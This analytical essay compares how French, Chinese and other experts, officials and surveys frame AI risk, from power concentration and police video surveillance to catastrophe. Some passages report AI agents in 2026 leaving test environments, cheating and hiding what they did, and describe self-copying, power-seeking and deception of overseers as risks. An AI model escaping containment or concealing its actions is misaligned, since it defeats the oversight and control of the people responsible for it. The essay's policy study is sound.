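European specialists in AI policy seem at first to care far more about power than about catastrophe. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreements over policy. In spring 2024, 55% of respondents chose the concentration of power in AI companies as one of the most prominent risks to democratic societies, while 23% chose the safety and security of advanced AI.

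The 55% is 12 of 22 people. Each could choose up to three of eight risks, so random picking would have given each risk up to 37.5%. Power was chosen about one and a half times as often as that, while in the worldwide Delphi study it was chosen about twice as often as random picking would predict. The question was also specifically about democracy, which favours answers such as power and disinformation. Extinction wasn't on the list.

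On broader questions, the same people ranked concentrated power and catastrophe almost equally. When they ranked seven emerging issues in AI governance, with 1 as the most important, concentration of power averaged 3.5 and the misalignment and safety risks of advanced models 3.8. When they ranked five aspects of AI governance by importance, acting against concentrated power averaged 3.05 and ensuring the safety of advanced models 3.0.

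The panel still seemed to put less weight on catastrophe. Several respondents said they were more concerned about near-term risks to society than about long-term existential risk. In a second round with 19 people, at least half disagreed that international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of frontier systems.

The panel's most common criticism of the EU's approach, again from 12 of the 22 respondents, was that it doesn't address the power of the largest American AI companies or the risk that industry will capture its regulators. This is a worry about both corporate and foreign power. Ojanen and colleagues don't give the respondents' nationalities, so the answers can't be taken to represent French opinion.

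### Does knowing more make people more worried?

Some of the most accomplished AI researchers disagree completely about how dangerous the technology is, so knowledge of AI doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao co-wrote a warning about extreme risks with them. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the chance of an existential catastrophe practically zero.

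*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. They rated their familiarity with ideas from ordinary machine learning and from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It was unknown to 63% of respondents, or known only by name.

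People who knew the safety ideas better tended to be more worried. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% believed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were also more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. That correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

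Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. But the causation could easily be reversed, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. A small group may also account for much of the correlation. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they were the best informed about safety and by far the most worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

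An experiment within the survey better tests whether knowledge causes worry. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was a summary of fears about misaligned AI by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. No text changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Fewer than a hundred people took part, and they read for only a few minutes, so the experiment can't rule out that years of study would have an effect. But it doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments to them.

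Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but many seemed to have reached the main idea, as 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. While 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% said that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable for someone who thinks the risk is real but smaller than the press suggests.

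Experts' fears may depend more on what they expect AI to become than on how much they know about it. In the London survey, 51% of researchers thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who disagreed. They were also more in favour of developing AI as quickly as possible, so expecting powerful AI can make people either more fearful or more impatient.

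Equally qualified researchers disagree about whether to expect AGI, and they can't yet check who is right. Knowledge could still explain the difference, because a correct expectation about AI is a form of knowledge, and the people who foresee AGI might be better informed in that sense. Both surveys also took place before the advances of 2026, which may have changed many experts' expectations.

The gap in knowledge is much larger between researchers and the public. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms that British pollsters had used with the public in 2023. Disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime were the top three for both groups. They differed far more about benefits. Over a third of the British public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. Knowing about AI, or choosing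 to work on it, seems to be linked more to greater hope than to different fears.

American data point the same way. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compared a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers with a 2018 poll of American adults. Both groups ranked data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving vehicles among the five most important of 13 challenges. The public attached more importance than the researchers to aligning AI with human values, which is some evidence against the idea that people dismiss misalignment out of ignorance.

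Among lay people, worry about AI didn't rise or fall steadily with use either, according to Gallup's poll of Americans. Using a chatbot is also a poor measure of understanding AI, since a person can write emails with one every day without knowing anything about how it works.

### Researchers trained in different countries

The 2019 survey provides a more direct test of whether expertise explains the differences, because all its respondents had papers accepted at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Zhang and colleagues grouped them by where they took their first degree.

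The groups mostly agreed about military uses of AI. All of them objected most to work on lethal autonomous weapons and least to work on logistics. But they disagreed about whom to trust with advanced AI. Researchers who had studied in the United States trusted the Chinese government, the Chinese military and three Chinese technology companies significantly less than those who had studied in China did. The Chinese-educated researchers also trusted Western companies more, and distinguished less between Western and Chinese companies.

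Researchers' views on rivalry between the United States and China also varied with where they were educated. On a scale from 0 to 3, those educated in China rated the importance of managing its risks at 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those educated in the United States and 1.59 for those educated in Europe. The difference between the China-educated and US-educated groups could be due to chance. The American public's rating was 2.52, well above the researchers' average of 1.77.

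These differences are about power, and they persist among people who read the same research and publish in the same places. Very few respondents worked in China, so most Chinese-educated researchers in the survey had probably moved abroad and kept some of the attitudes they grew up with. The emphasis explanation would predict this. But the evidence is modest, because the survey is seven years old and scientists who emigrate may differ from those who stay. The survey also doesn't show whether Chinese and American researchers differ over extinction.

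The London survey could help fill that gap. Judging by its published percentages, about 940 respondents worked in the United States, 300 in China and 130 in India. The paper's only national comparison, between researchers in Britain and the rest, found no substantial differences on any major issue. That slightly supports the expertise explanation, though Britain's public debate may be too similar to America's for the result to be strong evidence.

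A similar comparison for China and India would be more informative, but only a large difference would show up in the open answers. If Indian researchers named existential risk as often as everyone else, four or five of them would have named it.

### Who answers, and whose knowledge counts

Most experts who receive a survey about AI don't complete it, as the table shows. The shares are approximate.

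| Survey | When | Whom it approached | Responses analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | Specialists in AI risk and governance | 272; about 20% of those invited directly or through colleagues |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of recent AI papers | 4,260; 4% of those invited |
| AI Impacts, in Scientific American | 2023 | Authors at AI conferences and journals | 2,778; 14% |
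| Field | published 2025 | Mostly authors at a machine-learning conference | 111; 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524; 17% |
| Ojanen and colleagues, first round | April–May 2024 | European policymakers, academics, think tanks and industry | 22; 11% |

Experts who answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. Saeri and colleagues let experts nominate themselves, and acknowledge that the volunteers may be unusually concerned. If many sceptics refused to answer AI Impacts' questions, as Dietterich did, its results would also exaggerate researchers' fears. Zhang and colleagues, however, compared respondents with people who had ignored their invitation and saw no sign of serious bias, although respondents were less often cited and more likely to work in universities.

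The London survey was also available only in English and drew on people who publish in English. A researcher in Hangzhou or Chennai who answers such a survey may follow the international debate more closely than most colleagues do. Surveys like this probably make experts in different countries look more alike than they are, which would make knowledge seem to explain more of the differences between countries than it does.

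Knowing how AI systems work is also only one kind of relevant knowledge. A competition lawyer may know far more than a machine-learning researcher about how companies become dominant, and a political scientist may know more about how governments misuse surveillance. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out conferences devoted to ethics, fairness and accountability. One of Field's respondents, writing about misconceptions over catastrophic risk, considered "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" a more pressing danger than AI destroying humanity. Knowing the literature on instrumental convergence wouldn't necessarily change that person's priorities.

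Specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions across many subjects. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below their own panel's estimates of up to 21.5%. Some of the gap arises because the tournaments defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths, a far higher threshold than the panel's. It is impossible to tell how much is due to better judgement without asking both groups the same question.

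People in a country whose newspapers and ministries consult safety researchers will therefore hear more about catastrophe than people in a country whose ministries consult lawyers and economists, even if both countries have equally good experts of every kind. The two countries would differ in emphasis because they would use the same available knowledge differently.

Expertise therefore explains little of the difference among these four countries. French and American adults hardly differ on whether AI could destroy humanity, so there is little to explain there. When researchers with similar credentials differ by background, they disagree about which governments and companies to trust. People who are more familiar with safety research tend to worry somewhat more about catastrophe, but they may have learned about it because they were already worried.

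Knowledge probably matters most among people who have barely heard of AI. Someone who doesn't know what AI is can't fear its owners or a loss of control over it, and in some middle-income countries many adults can't even say how it will affect jobs. As more of them learn about AI, their first impressions will depend a good deal on which dangers their newspapers, politicians and employers talk about.

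## Why does the French debate stress sovereignty, surveillance and market power?

French officials mostly present AI as dangerous because of who will control it. The fullest statement of this view is the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), a report to the government by a panel of economists, researchers and executives. The panel saw a risk to society as a whole if a few countries, companies or individuals came to hold the most advanced technology. It dismissed "horror scenarios" and wrote that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity".

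The commission also considered catastrophe. Its chart of risks includes biosecurity and "critical emergent behavior" alongside concentration of power and mass surveillance. The members called an existential threat from AI hypothetical and thought it might never materialise, so they didn't think it could be "the alpha and omega" of French policy. But they thought it called for vigilance, and wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

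The members were reassuring about the models of early 2024. For example, they thought that generative AI made biological and chemical weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. Models have improved a great deal since, so the members might not write the same today.

When the commission warned of "losing control", it meant that France and Europe would lose control of their future by depending on AI built elsewhere. AI safety researchers mean something different by the phrase. In its report, the commission drew a parallel with China, which turned away from foreign trade and technology in the 17th century, when its income per head was 10% to 20% below that of Britain or France. By 1900 China's income per head was a tenth of theirs, and foreign powers were imposing unequal treaties on it.

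A country that fears this outcome has reason to develop AI faster. The commission proposed €5 billion of public investment a year for five years and noted that investment in AI was 20 times higher in the United States than in France. Someone who fears runaway AI is more likely to want to slow it down, so the two worries can lead to opposite policies.

The commission's concern about market power came from the previous wave of technology. In its account, Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft at first raised American productivity, but lax competition policy let them grow until they discouraged newcomers. These companies are dominant in AI from the start because they are among the few that control data and computing power.

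France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, took up the same problem on its own initiative in February 2024. Its opinion on competition in generative AI, *Avis 24-A-05* (2024), recommended better access to computing power and more transparency about technology giants' stakes in other companies, among other measures. The regulator's announcement of the opinion, *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2024), listed four questions about the technology: ethics, intellectual property, jobs and productivity.

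Members of parliament have also tended to discuss AI in terms of power. At a 2024 hearing, the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee heard that AI would profoundly affect relations between states, between populations and their governments, and between large companies and public authorities. *Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Pradal and Rambaud, 2024), the law committee's report, was about personal data and the use of generated content.

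Parliament's science office, OPECST, addressed the question of catastrophe more directly. In December 2023 it included "is artificial intelligence a threat?" among four public controversies, alongside topics such as pesticides and carbon capture. It returned to AI in November 2024 with *ChatGPT, et après ?*, a report by the deputy Alexandre Sabatou and the senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the rapporteurs told their colleagues that people should understand AI instead of fearing it.

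This suggests that fear comes largely from ignorance, a claim that the surveys of experts only weakly support. According to another Assemblée nationale record, the office heard a little over a year later that some changes were arriving faster than its members had imagined. The fear in that passage was about copyright.

Some of this emphasis comes from the institutions' legal duties. A competition authority could hardly have written its opinion about extinction, so the omission is weak evidence of what its staff believe. The AI commission is better evidence, because its members were free to discuss any risk and they still put concentration far ahead of extinction.

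### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government held the first global AI summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. France, China, India and the United States all signed its declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. President Emmanuel Macron's government renamed its own meeting, on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Its broader programme covered safety along with jobs, culture, innovation and AI in the public interest. The final declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

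Macron also used the summit to promote French industry. According to the Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit office, he announced the third phase of the national AI strategy there. The first phase focused on research and the second on spreading AI through the economy.

Anne Bouverot organised the summit as Macron's special envoy. She had co-chaired the AI commission and had already endorsed its view that catastrophic risk was hypothetical but deserved vigilance. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records her appearance at a hearing on the summit five days before it opened. The other two guests were an executive from Google France and a foreign ministry adviser on digital affairs. None of the three represented a group that works on catastrophic risk.

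France continued to work on safety despite the change of agenda. Shortly before the summit, the government set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. The commission had also wanted a World AI Organization that could set binding standards for AI systems and their audits, which would have gone well beyond anything agreed at Bletchley. But the summit gave safety less prominence just as governments were starting to build institutions for it.

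### The dispute over algorithmic video surveillance

French worry about state power is most concrete in the dispute over police cameras. In May 2023 parliament allowed a trial of algorithmic video surveillance for the Paris Olympics. The software searches live footage for events chosen in advance, such as an intrusion, an abandoned object or a crowd surge, and alerts a human operator, who decides what to do. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) explains that the law forbids facial recognition, any use of biometric data, and automatic matching with police files. The law also limited the trial to sporting, recreational and cultural events at serious risk and the transport serving them.

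The trial was due to end in March 2025, but parliament extended it to the end of 2027. In 2026 the government used a law-and-order bill known as Ripost to ask for three more years, partly to cover the Winter Olympics in the Alps. The bill also opened the trial to buildings and other public places at particular risk.

Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez called the software indispensable during the Senate debate. He said that operators sit in front of many screens and that the software merely alerts them when something abnormal happens. The Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie objected that it didn't work for crowd movements or weapons and gave uneven results for abandoned objects.

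If she is right, the present software is of little use for oppression, and other critics were more worried about what might follow it. Narassiguin, who had co-written the science office's report, said that nobody yet knew which freedoms AI might encroach on. Thomas Dossus, a Green senator, complained that the state was entrusting public space to algorithms and foreign companies, and running more and more experiments without evaluating them. His complaint is about both surveillance and sovereignty, since he distrusts the police's use of the software as well as its foreign suppliers.

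The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net opposes the law for similar reasons. Its *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) calls the law the interior minister's last "security gift" before the 2027 elections and argues that it greatly expands an already large police arsenal. The group also points to years of close cooperation between officials and the companies selling the technology.

French courts have restricted the use of these systems without rejecting them outright. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the Ripost law on 14 August. For sites under permanent threat, the Council limited each authorisation to three months, though officials can renew it.

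Without a specific law allowing it, Nice used software to monitor the streets outside schools for badly parked cars and alert the police. The data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected the system in April 2023 and later found it unlawful. Nice argued that a law permitting cameras also permits software to analyse their footage. According to Clubic's *Le Conseil d'État vient de tracer une ligne rouge* (2026), France's highest administrative court rejected that argument on 30 January 2026, ruling that automated analysis needs its own law.

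The judges objected to the change from a person looking at a screen when necessary to a machine examining everything all the time, even though few people would call a parking alert dangerous. The CNIL protects personal data, so it has a reason to act on cases like this one, while extinction is largely outside its remit.

Some local politicians want to go further than the minister. Aulnay-sous-Bois, a suburb of Paris with 550 cameras, tested the software between 2021 and 2023 and had to stop when the town wasn't selected for the Olympic trial. In AFP's *Vidéosurveillance et IA, sujet de discorde politique à Aulnay-Sous-Bois*, Mayor Bruno Beschizza says he wants the software back as soon as the law allows, partly to catch people who dump rubbish. He is also open to facial recognition near schools to identify convicted paedophiles. An opposition councillor, Oussouf Siby, compares living among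 the cameras to living in an open-air prison.

The head of the town's police expects that in ten years there may be nobody monitoring the cameras. Nuñez's defence depends on a human operator making the decisions, so this forecast gives his critics good reason to doubt that the current limits will last.

By October 2026 lawyers were still waiting for the ministerial order that would list the newly eligible sites. The trial still excludes demonstrations, and Clubic found no sign that police had used the software at the cost-of-living protests on 17 October, although police did film from drones. A prefect's residence in Bordeaux was vandalised that day, and Clubic asks whether such a building could now qualify as an exposed site. The two extensions support the critics' claim that temporary measures tend to spread. The Nice ruling and the exclusion of demonstrations show that legal limits have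 had some effect so far.

### The case against catastrophe talk

France also has some of the best-known critics of warnings about AI catastrophe. One of them, Yann LeCun, was a member of the AI commission. He has long argued that people want to dominate because of how they evolved, and that even an intelligent machine would have this desire only if an engineer built it in.

Safety researchers reply that instrumental convergence could lead a machine to seek power without any such desire. According to AFP's *Appels à réguler l'IA*, AI agents at American companies left their closed test environments in summer 2026, coordinated with one another, cheated and hid what they had done. These incidents give the reply some support because they make it harder to argue that AI behaves dangerously only if it is designed to, but they don't show that AI could destroy humanity.

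Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, was also on the commission. He objects more to the motives of the people giving the warnings. In February 2026 he said warnings of extreme risk were often "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September, Mistral responded that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position". Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, report that Mistral accused these incumbents of seeking regulation that would favour them over competitors.

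In its statement to AFP, Mistral accepted that models become powerful actors once people give them tools and some freedom to act, and that careless use of agents had already had serious consequences. Its remedy was suitable computing infrastructure, monitoring and strict separation of access rights. Mensch told CNBC on 29 September that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, adds that Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring systems for their agents and has no plans to slow down.

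Mistral and Anthropic therefore agree on many of the facts but propose different remedies. Mensch thinks a few companies were careless and that better containment would solve the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the technology is advancing faster than governments can regulate it, so the leading developers should coordinate and slow down. Mensch's explanation fits agents that escaped because somebody configured a test badly, but it is less convincing for future systems that might defeat good containment. His own remark that agents can do "things that you do not expect" is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

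The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, shared Mistral's suspicion. He told Reuters that he could clearly see the Americans' self-interest in making everyone behind them slow down. Clément Delangue, the French head of the French-American AI company Hugging Face, called for acceleration, even though AI agents had attacked his company in July. But he also endorsed Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies.

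### French people who take catastrophe seriously

A smaller group of French organisations works on catastrophic risk. One is CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who helped found it, also co-wrote *The AI Risk Spectrum*. In 2025 CeSIA helped launch an appeal for governments to agree on international limits for the most dangerous uses of AI.

People in France who worry about AI catastrophe don't necessarily neglect power or present-day harms. One 2026 issue of CeSIA's newsletter, *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, links to a warning about "uncontrolled power" developing through ever more capable AI, an investigation into poorly monitored DNA synthesis, and a lawsuit against OpenAI over a user's suicide.

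PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, makes a simpler argument. Its activists demonstrated outside the European Parliament in Brussels on 21 September. Clubic reports that the group's Belgian coordinator, Didier Coeurnelle, said nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of exploding in flight. He was referring to an estimate from within Anthropic that AI has more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity.

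This is a reasonable answer to Mensch, because a warning can be both self-interested and true. If the chance really were one in ten, Amodei's commercial motives would hardly matter. But the argument depends heavily on that number, which is one group's judgement. Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash from millions of flights, but there is no record of similar events from which to estimate this risk.

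Concern about losing control of AI has also reached mainstream policy institutes. In January 2024, the Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* called for a national AI authority. *Révolution des technologies de l'intelligence artificielle à l'horizon 2035* (Barichella, 2026), a study for the Institut Jacques Delors, considers how regulation and fixed limits could preserve human control over AI. French policy experts sometimes focus on this problem, even though the state's main reports give it little space.

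### What studies of the press can show

The best-known French research on AI in the media finds a similar division between distant and present dangers. In *Robots vs algorithms*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) describe a 2015 open letter about existential risk, whose signatories included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, as a milestone in the revival of older stories about AI. They call this kind of talk about the future "prophecy" and contrast it with "critique", which concerns the bias, discrimination and censorship that algorithms can cause in use.

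Crépel et al., in *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods*, used software to pick out critical articles from a collection of press coverage and then mapped which terms appeared together. They found two kinds of criticism, each with its own technologies, people and sense of time. One part of the map included killer robots and self-driving cars. The division came from how journalists wrote, so the researchers didn't have to decide beforehand which articles belonged on which side.

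These findings are weaker evidence about French newspapers than the researchers' nationality might suggest, because the terms on their map are in English and the articles probably were too. The findings do show that both kinds of criticism can exist within the same media, so finding articles about algorithmic bias in *Le Monde* would not show that France has an unusual debate. Showing that would require applying the same method to French and American newspapers over the same months and comparing the proportions. Both studies also came before the incidents of 2026, which gave reporters actual cases of AI agents escaping human control to write about.

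### Is sovereignty a sales pitch?

Mistral benefits when French people worry about foreign AI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, helped write the report that recommended large public investment in French AI, and customers who distrust American suppliers are more likely to choose a French one. In 2026 Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry that the army shouldn't let Anthropic's Mythos model scan its code, because this would create an almost irreversible dependence. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he added that Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities. His warning about national security therefore also promoted Mistral's competing product.

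France does depend on American AI. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its most capable models, and the company withdrew them worldwide. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* notes that this fitted Mistral's argument well, and *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a rush for sovereign AI well beyond France. After the shutdown, France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, warned in *Dependance Day ?* that rising prices and appeals to national security threatened wide access to AI.

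A Mistral representative also told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that Europe obviously couldn't compete without depending on non-European suppliers, though it could strengthen its position towards them. Mistral would have had little reason to admit this if it only wanted to frighten customers away from foreign technology.

Commercial interest also poorly explains the parts of the French debate that bring Mistral no obvious benefit. La Quadrature du Net opposes the French state and its suppliers. The CNIL criticized a French city over parking. The first phase of the national AI strategy began in 2018, so even the stress on sovereignty is older than Mistral, which is three years old.

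The American companies have commercial interests too. AFP reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for stock market listings at valuations of close to $1 trillion. It also reported that some specialists suspected the safety warnings were a publicity stunt. That seems less likely given that OpenAI then postponed its listing because of the safety concerns.

Commercial interest probably explains France's refusal to slow down better than it explains the original concern about sovereignty. A pause would leave Mistral behind its American competitors and reduce the government's return on its investment in French AI. Ordinary people have less at stake in Mistral's success, and more of them favoured a pause than opposed one. But they split almost evenly over letting France fall behind, which suggests that many may share the government's worry about dependence without wanting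 to move as fast.

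## How does China discuss AI risk?

Chinese officials, diplomats and scientists worry about different AI risks. Official domestic documents are mostly about social stability, control of information and national security, though they now also cover AI escaping human control. Abroad, diplomats criticise the countries that dominate AI. Some of China's best-known computer scientists warn of catastrophe in much the same terms as their Western colleagues. The official and diplomatic documents don't treat the Chinese state's own use of AI as a danger, and it is hard to tell how many Chinese people do.

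### The government's list of dangers

TC260, the national committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, set out a long list of AI's dangers in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which it expanded a year later. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, from risks in its use, which it sorts into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

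Control of information comes up repeatedly in the framework, which warns that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security" as well as citizens' lives and property. The cognitive risks it lists include "usage in launching cognitive warfare", which covers fake news, extremist propaganda and social media bots that influence what the public values and discusses. The ethical risks include "challenging traditional social order", because AI may change how people think about jobs, having children and education.

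The last risk on the list is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The committee describes it in a single sentence, saying that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". The committee also warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The French AI commission played down that danger in the same year, so Chinese officials sounded more worried than their French counterparts on this point.

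The framework also opposes some kinds of surveillance. It calls for strict measures against AI systems that profile users from their questions, and it warns that systems could label people by their behaviour and social status and then discriminate against them. But it doesn't mention that the police or a ministry might do these things. Its list of risks mentions government staff only as people who might leak secrets by typing them into an AI service.

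TC260 published a revised version, Framework 2.0, in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the work. Contributors included research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the committee kept the original structure but divided risks into finer categories and added principles for grading them.

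The new version of the framework puts more weight on catastrophe. It warns that AI could make sudden "leaps" in intelligence, seek power and end up "vying with humanity for control", as quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily. A new appendix says humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". It also covers jobs in more detail, predicting a marked decline in demand for traditional labour as capital, technology and data become more important.

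Two Chinese experts treated these additions as important. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's own website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the framework had brought existential risks into policy. Wang's list suggests that Chinese officials see no conflict between worrying about public order and worrying about extinction. Sheehan and Singer similarly write that AI escaping human control would also escape the Communist Party's control.

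Searching Chinese documents for "loss of control" would exaggerate this concern, however, because the phrase has several meanings. The 2024 framework uses it for failures in systems such as self-driving cars after misuse or an attack. In the 2025 version, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons means terrorists might learn how to make them. Neither meaning requires an AI to resist its operators. Tsinghua University's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025) notes that the term has no established definition for AI in Chinese literature and generally just means the opposite of control.

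The framework isn't binding either. Sheehan and Singer say that China's binding AI rules have mainly been about politically sensitive content, and less about privacy, discrimination and jobs, and they don't expect that to change. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that by 2025 the government had become cautious about new AI laws and preferred to exert influence through technical documents.

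These documents can still have consequences. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second framework, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, partly because of this record and partly because the regulator released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of at the United Nations a week later. If they are right, the passages on loss of control are probably more than an attempt to look responsible to foreigners. But they also think Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

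### Whose monopoly?

Chinese diplomats often criticise concentrated power when it is foreign. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the supply of AI technology. It also calls for developing countries to have a greater say in how the world governs AI. A report on managing AI risk by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024), a state research institute, highlights a different part of the initiative. It summarises Xi's message as a call to prevent risks and make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer.

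The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, also combines safety with wider access to AI. It stresses helping poorer countries with computing infrastructure and training. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

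The domestic framework also lists the complaint about foreign power as a safety risk. Under supply chain security, TC260 warns that certain countries may use "technology barriers and export restrictions" to cut off chips, software and tools. It doesn't name the United States, but the description fits American policy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy, and only under licence. On 16 November 2026 the United States also restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad.

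Like the French complaint about dependence on American AI, China's complaint has a factual basis and is obviously self-interested. Chinese companies would gain more than almost anyone from looser export controls, and China would have more allies in a worldwide forum than in a small group of rich countries. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that the system should be "fair and equitable".

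The French debate also includes people who object to how France's own police and ministries use AI. Chinese diplomats would be unlikely to raise similar objections, because diplomats everywhere avoid criticising their own government, so their silence about surveillance in China is not evidence that Chinese people are content with it.

### Scientists who warn about losing control

Several eminent Chinese scientists take the risk of an AI catastrophe as seriously as the Western scientists who warn about it. Andrew Yao co-wrote a warning about extreme risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and has joined them in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts that began in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval,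 seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving the people responsible for it.

Six months later, TC260's first framework warned of AI that copies itself and seeks external power. The scientists may have influenced the committee, but it could also have taken the language from safety researchers elsewhere, who were using similar terms.

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement by the American Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That year he also told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. He runs the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, which has polled Chinese people about pausing AI development.

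Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, connects the Chinese and international discussions. Three people from the organisation co-wrote the worldwide Delphi study. It has published reports in English on AI safety work in China since 2023. In 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Wang Yingchun works, released a framework for managing frontier AI risks.

Worry about catastrophe extends beyond scientists with Western co-authors. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Communist Party's Central Party School, compares what AI could do to the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He argues that earlier research treated AI as an ordinary social risk and neglected its effects on future generations. His remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University published a report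 on risks and ethics in "the age of superintelligence" for the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

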